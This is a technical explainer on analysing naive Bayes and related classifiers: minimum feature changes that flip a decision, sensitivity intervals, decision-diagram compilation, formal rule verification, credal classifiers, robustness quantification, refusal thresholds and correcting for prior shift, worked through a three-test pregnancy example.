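Classifiers with similar accuracy can differ widely in how many input changes it takes to reverse a decision. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) trained two neural networks of the same design to tell handwritten ones from twos, using different random starting values. The networks were 98.2% and 96.9% accurate. Across all possible 16-by-16 black-and-white images, reversing the decision took an average of 11.77 pixel changes for the more accurate network and 3.62 for the other. On real test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61, a much smaller gap. The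 average over real cases is more relevant because most possible images are noise that nobody would submit.

### Finding the fewest changes

For naive Bayes with yes/no features, a simple method finds the minimum number of changes:

1. For each feature, calculate how far changing its value would move the log-odds towards the threshold. Ignore any feature whose change would move it away.
2. Sort these effects from largest to smallest.
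3. Add them up in that order until the total is enough to cross the threshold.

When all three results are positive, the margin is 7.92. Changing the scan result to negative reduces it by 6.79, changing urine by 3.12 and changing blood by 2.71, so no single change reverses the decision. Changing the scan and urine together reduces the margin by 9.91, which is enough, so the minimum is two changes.

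The method always finds the smallest number of changes that reverses the decision, because no set of k changes can move the log-odds further towards the threshold than the k changes with the largest effects. This relies on the classifier adding its weights, so that changing one feature does not alter the effects of changing the others. For a feature with several values, the calculation uses the value that moves the log-odds furthest towards the threshold.

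*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of sort for the reverse problem of finding the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a decision, whatever the other values are. For a patient with three positive tests, the positive scan alone guarantees the decision. Finding one such set took at most a few tens of microseconds in experiments on 37 data sets.

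Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding the fewest input changes that reverse a decision takes polynomial time for linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes with yes/no features. The same problem is NP-complete for neural networks with several layers, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

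Sorting the changes by effect treats them all as equally likely. For a patient who isn't pregnant and has a positive urine test and two negative results, the method picks the scan, which has the largest effect. However, a false positive on the blood test would also reverse the decision and is over ten times as likely (10.6% against 1%). Finding the most likely set of errors instead requires weighting each change by its likelihood, which turns the task into a version of the knapsack problem. That problem is hard in general, although Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that workable algorithms exist for moderate numbers.

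Listing every smallest set of changes that reverses the decision is a more practical remedy, because a reviewer can then judge which ones are plausible. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) does this for random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, and for features with more than two values. With such features, whether the decision reverses also depends on the new value. In one example, a patient who is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight is classified as susceptible to a disease. Changing the blood type to O and the weight to normal reverses the decision, but changing them to AB and underweight doesn't.

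### How far the prior and the weights can move

Chan and Darwiche ask how much the prior could change before any decision changed. A new prior adds the same amount to every input's log-odds, so only the inputs nearest the threshold on each side matter. They define two numbers:

- α is the lowest log-odds of any input that the classifier accepts. Here it is 3.327, from positive urine and blood tests with a negative scan.
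- β is the highest log-odds of any input that it rejects. Here it is 0.619, from a positive urine test with two negative results.

Chan and Darwiche call α and β themselves the margins. Their distances from the threshold are 1.13 and 1.58, as in the table above.

All eight decisions stay the same as long as α remains at or above the threshold of 2.197 and β remains below it. The prior's log-odds, currently 1.901, can therefore range from 0.772 up to 3.479, which corresponds to probabilities from 0.684 to 0.970. If a clinic had the same test error rates but only 75% of its patients were pregnant, refitting the prior would not change any decision.

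α and β also give the range of acceptable thresholds. Any probability threshold above 0.65 and up to 0.965 produces the same eight decisions. Someone who thinks a false "pregnant" is only three times as bad as a missed pregnancy and someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad should therefore choose the same rule.

The calculation for a feature's weights is similar, but each value of the feature has its own α and β. Among inputs with a negative urine test, for example, α is 4.295 and β is 0.210. Chan and Darwiche report the two urine intervals below, and the same formula gives the rest.

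| Result | Current weight | Weights that leave every decision unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Urine positive | +1.920 | 0.791 to 3.498 |
| Urine negative | −1.196 | −3.294 to 0.791 |
| Blood positive | +1.798 | 0.669 to 3.785 |
| Blood negative | −0.910 | −3.007 to 0.669 |
| Scan positive | +4.500 | 2.402 or more |
| Scan negative | −2.293 | −3.422 to −0.714 |

Each pair of intervals assumes that the prior and the other tests stay the same. Errors in several learned probabilities at once need a different analysis.

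Chan and Darwiche describe a better urine test, which misses 10% of pregnancies instead of 27% and gives 5% false positives instead of 10.7%. Its weights would be 2.890 and −2.251, both inside the intervals, so the classifier would make the same decision for each pattern of results. It would still make fewer errors, because more patients would get the correct urine result.

These intervals are not operational limits, because the classifier stops catching 90% of pregnancies when the scan misses 18.8% of them, while the scan could miss up to about 48% before refitting its weights changed any decision. Between those two figures, retraining on perfectly accurate data would produce the same eight decisions and the same shortfall.

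### Compiling the classifier into a decision diagram

Anyone can find α and β in a list of eight inputs, but 30 yes/no features give about a billion inputs, and any of them could be among the nearest to the threshold. Chan and Darwiche solve this by compiling the classifier into an ordered decision diagram, the kind of flow chart described earlier, with the features in a fixed order.

Suppose the diagram checks the urine test, then the blood test, then the scan. After the urine and blood results, the running total of the log-odds is 5.619, 2.912, 2.503 or −0.205. A positive scan adds 4.500 and a negative scan subtracts 2.293. Any total from −2.303 up to 4.490 therefore leads to "pregnant" after a positive scan and "not pregnant" after a negative one. Three of the four totals are in this range, so they can share one node. The fourth, 5.619, leads to "pregnant" either way.

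The algorithm stores such a range for every node. It starts with the two end points, where "pregnant" covers totals of at least 2.197 and "not pregnant" covers all lower totals. A total is in any other node's range if, for every value of the next feature, the resulting total falls in the range of the corresponding child. When the algorithm reaches a new running total, it builds a new node only if no existing node at that depth covers that total. The range of the top node in the finished diagram is 0.772 to 3.479, which is the interval for the prior. The algorithm finds it without listing the inputs.

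Merging also limits the diagram's size. Let n be the number of features and b the largest number of values that any of them has. After k features there are at most bᵏ paths, and so at most bᵏ nodes. There are also at most bⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 nodes, because the remaining features have at most bⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations and the decision for each can switch only once as the running total rises. The smaller of these two bounds is largest around the middle of the diagram, where it is about b^(n/2). The total running time is O(n b^(n/2)). For 30 yes/no features, the diagram has at most 98,317 nodes.

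Real diagrams were smaller still. On random classifiers with 30 yes/no features, Chan and Darwiche's diagrams averaged 66,160 nodes when they chose the feature order at random, and about 50,100 when they sorted the features by their effect on the log-odds. For classifiers trained on public data sets, they tried about 100 orders each and reported the smallest diagram:

| Data set | Features | Possible inputs | Nodes |
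|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 19,683 | 58 |
| Votes | 16 | 65,536 | 396 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 10⁹ | 4,405 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 9,644 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 10¹¹ | 59,905 |

A diagram of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds to build on the computers of 2003.

Marques-Silva and colleagues later got less encouraging results when they ran a newer compiler, which builds a related kind of diagram, on naive Bayes classifiers for their 37 data sets. It finished only 9 of the classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The compiler accepts only yes/no features, so they first had to split each feature with several values into a group of yes/no features, which probably made the task harder. A team planning to rely on a diagram should try building one before the safety argument depends on it.

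Rounding the weights can help. Shi and colleagues show that if all the weights and the threshold are integers, the number of nodes grows only in proportion to n times the sum of their absolute values. They tested this on a linear classifier with 256 pixel features, far too many for the exact method. With weights rounded to two digits, the classifier was still 98.6% accurate at telling zeros from ones, but at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Any proof then applies to the rounded classifier, so that is the version to deploy.

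A diagram is most useful for questions about the whole set of inputs. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting the inputs a linear classifier accepts is intractable in general. Once the diagram has been built, however, counting them takes time proportional to its size. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) similarly finds that, for linear classifiers, it is easy to check whether some feature values settle the decision for one input, but coNP-complete to check whether the same features settle it for every input. All known methods for the second check take exponential time in the worst case. If two classifiers have diagrams with the same feature order, an engineer can also quickly check whether they ever disagree, for example to confirm that rounding or retraining has left every decision unchanged.

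### Proving statements about every input

An assessor may want to prove that a classifier always follows some rule. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) applied decision diagrams to this task, with case studies in medical diagnosis and educational assessment. Two especially useful kinds of rule are if-then rules, which require a certain output whenever some features have certain values, and monotonicity rules, which require that raising a feature's value never moves the decision in the wrong direction.

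Checking a rule against a plain naive Bayes classifier often requires no diagram. The rule "if the scan is positive, output pregnant" can be checked by giving every other feature its least favourable value and adding up the weights. Negative urine and blood tests leave a log-odds of 4.295, which is above the threshold, so the rule holds for every input. The rule "if the urine test is positive, output pregnant" fails because negative results on the other two tests reduce the log-odds to 0.619, which is below the threshold. The same method works with thousands of features. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that checking if-then and monotonicity rules is coNP-complete for neural networks.

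Switching a yes/no feature from no to yes always changes the log-odds by the same amount, but the effect of a feature with more values may not be monotonic. Suppose a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier models body temperature with a mean of 37.0°C and a standard deviation of 0.3°C in healthy people, and a mean of 38.0°C and a standard deviation of 0.8°C in people with an infection. The weight of evidence for infection is +1.4 at 36°C, −1.8 at 37°C and +4.6 at 38°C. With even prior odds and no other evidence, the decision therefore changes from "infected" to "healthy" and back to "infected" as the temperature rises. Low temperatures do sometimes accompany severe infections, but this classifier would produce the pattern purely because temperatures vary more in the infected group.

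These shortcuts do not apply when features depend on one another. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012) proves that deciding monotonicity is extremely hard for Bayesian networks in general. Shih and colleagues note that deciding it with a diagram for yes/no features takes time at most proportional to the square of the diagram's size.

In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) translate the diagram into logical conditions and pass them to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the conditions or proves that none exist. To check an if-then rule, they use the solver to search for an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets the wrong output. Any input it finds is a counterexample that an expert can examine, and if none exists, the rule holds for every input.

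The monotonicity check searches for three increasing values of a feature where the decision goes from yes to no and back to yes, or the reverse. It uses three copies of the classifier and fixes some of the other features at values the user chooses. The published algorithm doesn't appear to force the remaining features to be equal across the copies, so a reviewer should confirm that a counterexample changes only the feature being tested.

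On five public Bayesian networks with 3 to 76 variables, compilation took between 2 and 280 seconds. Each check then took between 0.3 milliseconds and 6.6 seconds on average. A team could compile a classifier once and run hundreds of checks overnight. However, the largest diagram had only 17 levels, so these times are weak evidence of how long the process would take for classifiers with many more features.

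Stepka and colleagues also trained ten networks to rate loan applicants, using 10,000 credit records. These were not naive Bayes classifiers, because the training method allowed links between features. They then checked the networks against 11 if-then rules describing applicants who should always get a positive rating. One network that satisfied seven of the rules was 72.3% accurate on test data, while another that satisfied none was 72.4% accurate. Five of the ten satisfied none of the rules, and their accuracy would not have shown this.

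The monotonicity check used debt-free applicants with a high net worth, steady employment in a mid-income profession and a first-rate payment record. If such applicants would be approved with either poor or wealthy assets, they should never be refused with average assets. Seven networks passed and three failed, including the one that had satisfied the most if-then rules, so passing one kind of check is no reason to skip the other. A pass can also be trivial, since a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies every monotonicity rule.

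*BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) later introduced a general language for such questions. It covers probabilities as well as decisions, so a user can ask whether a probability stays above 0.9 given certain evidence, whether two variables are independent, or what would happen if one of the learned probabilities were different.

### Proof and truth

A proof about the decision function does not show whether its decisions are correct. The three-test classifier provably outputs "pregnant" after every positive scan, and it would still do so if the scanner broke and returned a positive result for everyone. In the loan study, the network that obeyed the most rules still misclassified more than a quarter of the test cases.

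Proofs turn a huge number of decisions into short statements that experts can reject. Shi and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones with 98.7% accuracy. They proved that, for one image, three white pixels were enough to guarantee the answer "zero", whatever the other 253 pixels showed. Anyone who can read digits would reject that rule. When the researchers filled in the remaining pixels to draw something that looked like a one, the network classified it as a zero. The proof was correct, and it revealed a fault that the accuracy figure did not show. Similarly, the algorithm in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* found that a real network for cancer care violated a monotonicity property of its medical field.

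Verification is better at ruling classifiers out than at approving them. If experts are sure of a rule, one realistic counterexample is enough to show that the classifier needs fixing or a narrower operating domain. A solver may also return unrealistic counterexamples, because it searches all combinations of values, including some that no patient or applicant could have. A proof that the classifier follows a rule is only as useful as the rule, and experts can write rules only for failures they have thought of.

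Experts may also reject a decision that follows correctly from the requirements. A doctor who objects to "not pregnant" for a patient with a 65% chance of pregnancy may be disputing the nine-to-one ratio of harms used to set the threshold. The decision would change only if that ratio fell below about 1.9 to one.

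## How much error in the model a prediction can withstand

The intervals for the prior and the weights cover errors in only one part of the model, but all the learned probabilities come from the same limited data and are usually all somewhat wrong. An engineer can try to estimate how wrong the model is, or calculate how wrong it could be before a given prediction changed. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) calls the first uncertainty quantification and the second robustness quantification. An engineer can calculate this tolerance without knowing the model's actual error, just as one can calculate a bridge's load limit without knowing what traffic will cross it.

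Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model. For example, it would still be uncertain which patients with three negative tests are pregnant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from differences between the model and reality. Too little training data, the independence assumption or a change in the population can cause these differences.

The simplest uncertainty measure is one minus the stated probability of the chosen class. A more elaborate method trains about ten classifiers on random resamples of the training data. Total uncertainty is the entropy of their average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. If all ten classifiers give a probability of 0.5, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If five give 0 and five give 1, the total is again one bit, but all of it is epistemic, because the classifiers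 disagree and each one's entropy is zero.

Both measures rely on data that may itself be flawed. If a clinic's records happen to contain too few false positives, most resamples of those records will have too few as well. Resampling also can't show how patients at another clinic differ.

### A classifier that can return several classes

*A Credal Approach to Naive Classification* (Zaffalon, 1999) replaces the single probabilities in naive Bayes with sets of probabilities, called credal sets. The naive credal classifier returns more than one class when the data do not determine a single class. *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, 2001) shows how to learn the credal sets from small or incomplete samples.

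The method adds s hypothetical cases to the training data without specifying their feature values. If n of N real cases have some feature value, the probability of that value can range from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). With s = 1, the range is 0.82 to 0.91 for a value seen in 9 of 10 cases, and 0.899 to 0.900 for a value seen in 900 of 1,000.

One class dominates another if it is more probable under every combination of probabilities in the set. The classifier returns every class that no other class dominates. With two classes, it returns either one or both, and returning both amounts to giving no answer. Setting s to zero gives ordinary naive Bayes, while a large enough s makes every answer uninformative, as *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) points out.

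Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, compared an extended version of the credal classifier with ordinary naive Bayes on 18 public data sets. They trained on half of each data set and deleted 5% of the feature values at random. The credal classifier returned a single class for 91.1% of cases, and naive Bayes was right on 83.2% of those. Where the credal classifier returned several classes, naive Bayes was right only 48.4% of the time, and its accuracy was lower than on the single-class cases in every data set.

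The probabilities from naive Bayes would not have revealed all of the difficult cases. When naive Bayes gave its chosen class a probability above 90%, the credal classifier still returned several classes for 1.5% of cases. Naive Bayes was right on 54% of these and on 94% of the others. In a separate test on heart scans with only 67 training cases, the credal classifier returned several classes whenever naive Bayes gave its chosen class a probability below 75%, and naive Bayes did no better than guessing on those cases.

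An answer with several classes can still be useful. In the data sets with more than two classes (8.8 on average), the undecided answers contained an average of 2.6 classes and included the right one 84% of the time. How much credit such an answer deserves depends partly on how risk-averse the user is, according to *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*.

A single-class answer is weaker reassurance than it may seem, because the credal classifier allows for uncertainty about the prior but not for sampling error. Suppose a team estimates the urine test's false-positive rate from 28 people, 3 of whom had false positives. With s = 1, the classifier considers rates from 10.3% to 13.8%. The standard error of the estimate is almost six percentage points, so the true rate could easily lie outside that range. A larger s would widen the range, but someone has to choose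 its value.

### Deriving the robustness values

Detavernier and De Bock avoid choosing the size of the set. They enlarge it until the prediction is no longer guaranteed, and the size at which this happens is the robustness value. For this they use ε-contamination, which replaces a learned distribution q with

(1 − ε)q + εq*

where q* can be any distribution at all. It is as if a share ε of cases came from an unknown source. Adding s hypothetical cases to N real ones has the same effect, with ε = s/(N + s).

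The global robustness value contaminates the joint distribution of classes and features. Let ĉ be the predicted class, c its closest rival and f the observed features. The most damaging q* puts all its probability on the combination of c and f, so the prediction stops being guaranteed when

(1 − ε)p(c, f) + ε = (1 − ε)p(ĉ, f)

Writing Δ for p(ĉ, f) − p(c, f) and solving for ε gives

ε_global = Δ / (1 + Δ)

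The local robustness value contaminates each of the classifier's probability tables separately: the prior, and the distribution of each feature within each class. The worst case reduces every probability that supports ĉ to (1 − ε) times its learned value. It also raises every probability that supports c from q to (1 − ε)q + ε. Dividing both products by the common powers of (1 − ε), and writing t for ε/(1 − ε), gives the condition

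(p(c) + t) · (p(f₁ | c) + t) · … · (p(fₙ | c) + t) = p(ĉ, f)

The left side increases with t, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. With more than two classes, the value is the smallest t at which any rival class reaches equality.

Take the patient with positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan, and suppose the classifier simply picks the more probable class. The joint probability with "pregnant" is 0.87 × 0.73 × 0.64 × 0.10 = 0.0406. The condition is therefore

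(0.13 + t)(0.107 + t)(0.106 + t)(0.99 + t) = 0.0406

The solution is t = 0.209, or ε = 0.173. There, the share of patients who are pregnant has fallen from 87% to 72%, the false-positive rates of the urine and blood tests have both risen from about 11% to 26%, and the tests' detection rates have fallen. The prediction does not change under any combination of smaller errors of this kind.

If the blood test and the scan are both negative, the right-hand side falls to 0.0229 and the third factor becomes 0.894 + t, which gives ε = 0.035. The prediction now changes if the share of pregnant patients falls to 84% and the urine test's false-positive rate rises to 14%, along with similarly small changes elsewhere.

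The same calculation gives values for all eight patterns:

| Urine | Blood | Scan | More probable class | Its stated probability | Global value | Local value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | pregnant | >0.999 | 0.268 | 0.409 |
| + | − | + | pregnant | 0.999 | 0.171 | 0.313 |
| − | + | + | pregnant | 0.999 | 0.119 | 0.282 |
| − | − | + | pregnant | 0.987 | 0.070 | 0.161 |
| + | + | − | pregnant | 0.965 | 0.038 | 0.173 |
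| + | − | − | pregnant | 0.650 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| − | + | − | pregnant | 0.552 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| − | − | − | not pregnant | 0.924 | 0.086 | 0.183 |

The stated probability and the local value mostly agree, but they rank three patterns in opposite orders. A lone positive scan has a higher stated probability than three negative results (0.987 against 0.924) but a lower local value. The confidence in the lone scan comes almost entirely from the scan's false-positive rate of 1%. If the true rate were 5%, that evidence would be five times weaker, whereas the same four-point error in a rate of 50% would hardly matter.

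The global value behaves differently because Δ is the gap between the classifier's probabilities for the two classes, multiplied by the probability of the whole pattern. Only 4.2% of patients have positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan, so the global value for that pattern could not exceed about 0.04 even if the classifier were certain. With dozens of features, nearly every pattern is rare, so nearly every global value is tiny. Ranking inputs by global value can still be informative, but much of that information is about how common each input is.

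A robustness value also depends on the decision rule. With the three-test classifier's actual threshold of 0.9, the output for a patient with two positive tests and a negative scan is still "pregnant", but the local value falls from 0.173 to 0.047. For a patient whose blood test is also negative, the output becomes "not pregnant", with a local value of 0.127. The second patient's prediction is now more robust than the first's, which reverses their earlier order, so a team should calculate the values with the threshold it intends to use.

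The amount of error a prediction can withstand also depends on the choice of neighbourhood. At ε = 0.173, contamination can raise a rate of 1% to 18% but can lower a rate of 10% only to 8.3%. Total variation distance, which allows up to δ of the probability to move anywhere, has the same limit for rises and falls. For the two patients above, it gives 0.076 instead of 0.173 and 0.018 instead of 0.035 under the more-probable-class rule. Values from different neighbourhoods are not comparable, and none of them is a probability of error.

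### Do the values pick out the wrong predictions?

The usual test of a measure of trust in predictions is an accuracy-rejection curve. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) uses these curves to compare classifiers that may decline to answer. A tester sorts held-out cases from least to most trusted, refuses them in that order and plots accuracy on the remaining cases against the share refused. If the measure works, the curve rises. The area under it is the average accuracy over all refusal rates.

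In their 2025 experiment, Detavernier and De Bock used synthetic data to control how far the training data differed from the test data. The problem had three classes and four features, and each feature had two to four values. The test distribution was a mixture of a distribution that satisfied the naive assumption (70%) and a random one that did not (30%). For training, they replaced 0%, 20% or 40% of the test distribution with another random distribution and drew 25, 50 or 100 cases. They used 100 training sets for each of the nine settings and tested every classifier on the same 1,000 cases.

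The curves for the uncertainty measures fell as the training sets shrank and the shift grew. The curves for the two robustness values stayed relatively high, dropping considerably only with 25 training cases and the largest shift, and varied less from one training set to another. Even with 100 training cases and no shift, the robustness values were competitive with the uncertainty measures.

A plausible explanation is that small samples produce misleadingly small probabilities. If a feature value never occurs with one class among 25 cases, naive Bayes treats it as strong evidence against that class. A small amount of contamination is enough to cancel that evidence, so the prediction gets a low robustness value. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and all 100 training sets in each setting shared a single test distribution. The results are good evidence about that problem, but little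 evidence of how often real problems resemble it.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, then compared the local value with uncertainty measures on 14 public data sets. With the full training sets, the local value had the largest area under the curve on 6 of them, while no uncertainty measure was best on more than 3. When they trained on only 50 cases and corrupted 20% of the feature values in those cases, the local value was best on 9. On one data set of student results, its area was 0.898, compared with 0.857 for the stated probability. But on the Adult income data with full training, the stated probability had the larger area, 0.919 compared with 0.889.

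The global value did much worse than it had on the synthetic data. On the SPECT heart data, which has 22 features, its area was 0.574, compared with 0.946 for the stated probability. A user who trusted the predictions with the highest global values would have trusted many of the wrong ones.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, tested 11 of the same data sets with contamination, total variation and a third neighbourhood, chi-squared divergence, which lets a probability q vary by √(δq(1 − q)) in either direction. When δ = 1/N, this equals the standard error of a proportion estimated from N cases, so the chi-squared neighbourhood resembles ordinary sampling error more closely than the other two. The table gives naive Bayes's average accuracy on the cases that remained.

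| Share refused | Chi-squared | Total variation | Contamination | Total uncertainty (ten classifiers) | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.22% | 82.00% | 82.13% | 82.51% | 82.24% |
| 25% | 85.30% | 84.73% | 85.14% | 85.41% | 85.06% |
| 75% | 91.58% | 90.48% | 91.22% | 91.28% | 91.10% |
| 90% | 93.14% | 91.74% | 92.62% | 92.27% | 91.64% |

At refusal rates most systems could tolerate, the choice of measure hardly matters. At 10%, total uncertainty is about 0.3 points ahead of the stated probability, and at 90%, chi-squared is ahead by 1.5 points. The larger gap is less certain because the smallest data set has only 323 cases, about 129 of them for testing, so refusing 90% left about 13 in each run. Detavernier and De Bock ran ten splits and declined to name a best measure. They do note that the robustness values are more practical, since they require only the trained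 classifier, while total uncertainty requires training ten more classifiers.

This later test conflicts with the synthetic results less than it seems to. Its training and test cases came from the same sources, and its training sets were mostly much larger than 100 cases. The 2025 experiment also found little difference under those conditions. The case for using robustness values is strongest when a team has little data or expects the conditions of use to differ from those in training, but so far the evidence comes only from artificial shifts and from work by the same two researchers.

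### Combining the two signals

A prediction can have a high stated probability and a low robustness value, as the lone positive scan nearly does, so the two may catch different errors. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, combined them by ranking the cases on each measure and averaging the ranks:

combined rank = γ × (rank by uncertainty) + (1 − γ) × (rank by robustness)

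The weight γ was chosen to give the largest area under the curve on the training data. On a breast cancer data set, combining entropy with the global value raised accuracy by more than one percentage point at a refusal rate of 10%, which cut the errors among the accepted cases by more than half. The area under the curve rose only from 0.9968 to 0.9978, because the orderings did equally well at higher refusal rates. A team that expects to refuse 10% of cases should therefore compare the curves at 10% rather than the areas under them.

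Across the 14 data sets, combining entropy with the global value beat using either alone on 8, while combining entropy with the local value did so on only 4. The 2026 study of the same data sets found the same counts with a different uncertainty measure and a correction against overfitting. The global value may be a poor guide alone but a useful supplement because it depends on how common the input is, which the stated probability does not.

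The learned weight γ can be far from the best one. On one of the student data sets, the 2026 method set γ to 1, which ignores robustness, although 0.01 would have been best on the test cases. The combination scored 0.931 there, and the local value alone scored 0.944. The method also set γ to 1 on several other data sets, which made the combination identical to the uncertainty measure.

Ranks exist only within a batch, but most systems receive cases one at a time. A deployed version would therefore need a stored reference set in which to look up each new case's two ranks.

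### Choosing when to refuse

To choose a refusal threshold, a team plots accuracy against refusal rate on held-out cases and finds the lowest refusal rate at which accuracy meets the requirement. The robustness value or stated probability of the last refused case becomes the threshold. The team should then check the threshold on fresh cases, because choosing the best of many measures and thresholds on one sample makes the result look better than it is.

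The curve for the three-test classifier has only a few steps. These figures assume that the model's probabilities are right, that it picks the more probable class, and that it rejects the patterns with the lowest predicted probabilities first.

| Patterns refused (urine, blood, scan) | Share refused | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 96.4% |
| − + − | 2.7% | 97.6% |
| − + − and + − − | 6.2% | 98.8% |
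| − + −, + − − and − − − | 17.4% | 99.7% |

If the requirement is 98.5%, the classifier has to refuse two patterns. Any threshold on the local value between 0.035 and 0.161 would select the same two, whose values are 0.011 and 0.035.

The two measures rank the next pattern to refuse differently. Ranking by the local value puts the lone positive scan next, and refusing it raises the refusal rate to 14.0% and leaves accuracy at 98.8%. Ranking by the stated probability puts three negative results next, which is clearly better if the model is right. But if the scan's false-positive rate is above 6.4% instead of the assumed 1%, the lone positive scan is the riskier pattern. At 10%, predictions for that pattern are wrong 12% of the time, compared with 8% for three negatives. The better order depends on how much the team trusts the 1% assumption.

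*Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option* notes that the error rate and the refusal rate trade off against each other. Out of 10,000 patients, refusing the first two patterns sends 624 to someone else and avoids 245 errors, or about 2.5 refusals per error avoided. Refusing three negative results as well adds 1,112 refusals but avoids only 85 more errors, or about 13 refusals per error avoided. That step makes sense only if an error is more than 13 times as bad as a refusal.

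These errors disappear only if the refused cases get new information. A doctor who sees only the same three results would also be wrong about 245 of the 624 patients. Another test might settle most of these cases, but it would cost money and take time. If a mail filter refuses to classify a message but delivers it anyway, the effect is the same as classifying it as legitimate. The specification therefore has to state what the system does after a refusal, and how many refusals the available people or tests can handle.

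A classifier with high overall accuracy can still be unreliable for one of its outputs. When it gives no answer for the first two patterns, its accuracy is 98.8%, but 7.6% of the remaining "not pregnant" answers are wrong. A team should therefore also draw a separate curve for each output.

### Robust predictions that are wrong

The three-negatives pattern has a local value of 0.183, higher than the value for two positive tests with a negative scan. The prediction for this pattern is still wrong for one patient in 13. Robustness concerns only which class is more probable, not whether a particular patient is an exception. Detavernier and De Bock accept that if the model were exactly right, its probabilities would be the best possible guide to reliability, and robustness values would add nothing.

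The model's error may also exceed the value. If the scanner breaks and returns a positive result for everyone, a patient with negative urine and blood tests has a 45% chance of pregnancy, not the 98.7% the model predicts. The local value for that pattern is 0.161, and the calculation cannot show that the actual error is far larger. To use the value as a guarantee, the team needs separate evidence that the errors in every table are smaller than the value.

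Dependence between features is harder to cover, because the local neighbourhood contains only naive Bayes models. The global neighbourhood includes models with dependent features, but every combination must keep at least (1 − ε) of its learned probability. Suppose again that the urine and blood tests respond to the same hormone. Under the naive assumption, 17% of pregnant patients have a negative urine test and a positive blood test, while with the shared hormone only 0.4% do. The global neighbourhood would not include the true model until ε reached 0.98, but a global value can never exceed one half. A team that suspects double counting therefore has to test for it directly, even if the predictions appear robust.

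## When the population of cases changes

A naive Bayes classifier takes its prior and its weights of evidence from its training cases, and both can be wrong for the cases it meets in use. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one met in use. There are three main kinds:

- Prior shift changes how common each class is, but cases of the same class look the same as before. The prior becomes wrong and the weights stay right.
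- Covariate shift changes how common each pattern of features is, but a given pattern still indicates each class with the same probability. Probabilities that were right stay right, though accuracy can change because the mix of easy and hard cases changes.
- Concept shift changes the relation between features and classes, so the same finding no longer carries the same evidence. The weights become wrong.

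Correcting for one kind of shift can do harm when the shift is of another kind. Suppose a clinic uses the three-test classifier only for patients whose urine and blood results disagree. This is covariate shift, and every probability the classifier gives is as correct as before. Accuracy still falls from 95.1% to 90.6%, because a larger share of these patients have the patterns that the classifier often gets wrong. About 94% of them are pregnant, compared with 87% originally, so the change could easily be mistaken for prior shift. But if only the urine test is positive, resetting the prior to 94% would raise the probability of pregnancy from 0.65, which is correct, to 0.81.

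### Half the patients pregnant instead of 87%

Suppose a second clinic installs the classifier unchanged. Half of its patients are pregnant, and the three tests have the same error rates as before. For a patient with positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan, the classifier still gives a log-odds of 3.327 and a probability of 0.965. But the log-odds of a 50% prior is zero, so the correct total is the evidence from the tests alone, 1.426, or a probability of 0.81. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so the output should be "not pregnant".

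The other seven decisions are still right. One had to change because a prior of 50% is outside the range (68.4% to 97.0%) in which every decision stays the same.

| | 87% pregnant | 50% pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies detected | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| "Pregnant" answers that are wrong | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| "Not pregnant" answers that are wrong | 27% | 5.2% |

The detection rate is the same in both clinics because it depends only on how the tests behave in pregnant patients. Overall accuracy improves, but a "pregnant" answer is now nearly seven times as likely to be wrong. If a false "pregnant" is nine times as bad as a missed pregnancy, the unchanged classifier causes 29% more expected harm than one with the right prior.

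### Correcting the prior

If the clinic knows the new class frequencies, it can correct the output without retraining anything:

corrected log-odds = old log-odds − log-odds of old prior + log-odds of new prior

For the patient above, this is 3.327 − 1.901 + 0 = 1.426. With more than two classes, the clinic multiplies each class's stated probability by the class's new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one.

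Often nobody knows the new frequencies, because it takes weeks or months to find out which answers were right. Under prior shift, the clinic can estimate them from unlabelled cases. Let d be the classifier's detection rate, e its false-positive rate and r the share of new patients for whom it outputs "pregnant". If π is the unknown share of pregnant patients, then r = πd + (1 − π)e, and therefore

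π = (r − e) / (d − e)

At the second clinic, 48.4% of outputs are "pregnant", so π = (0.484 − 0.021) / (0.947 − 0.021) = 0.50. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of π is about 1.7 percentage points if d and e are known exactly.

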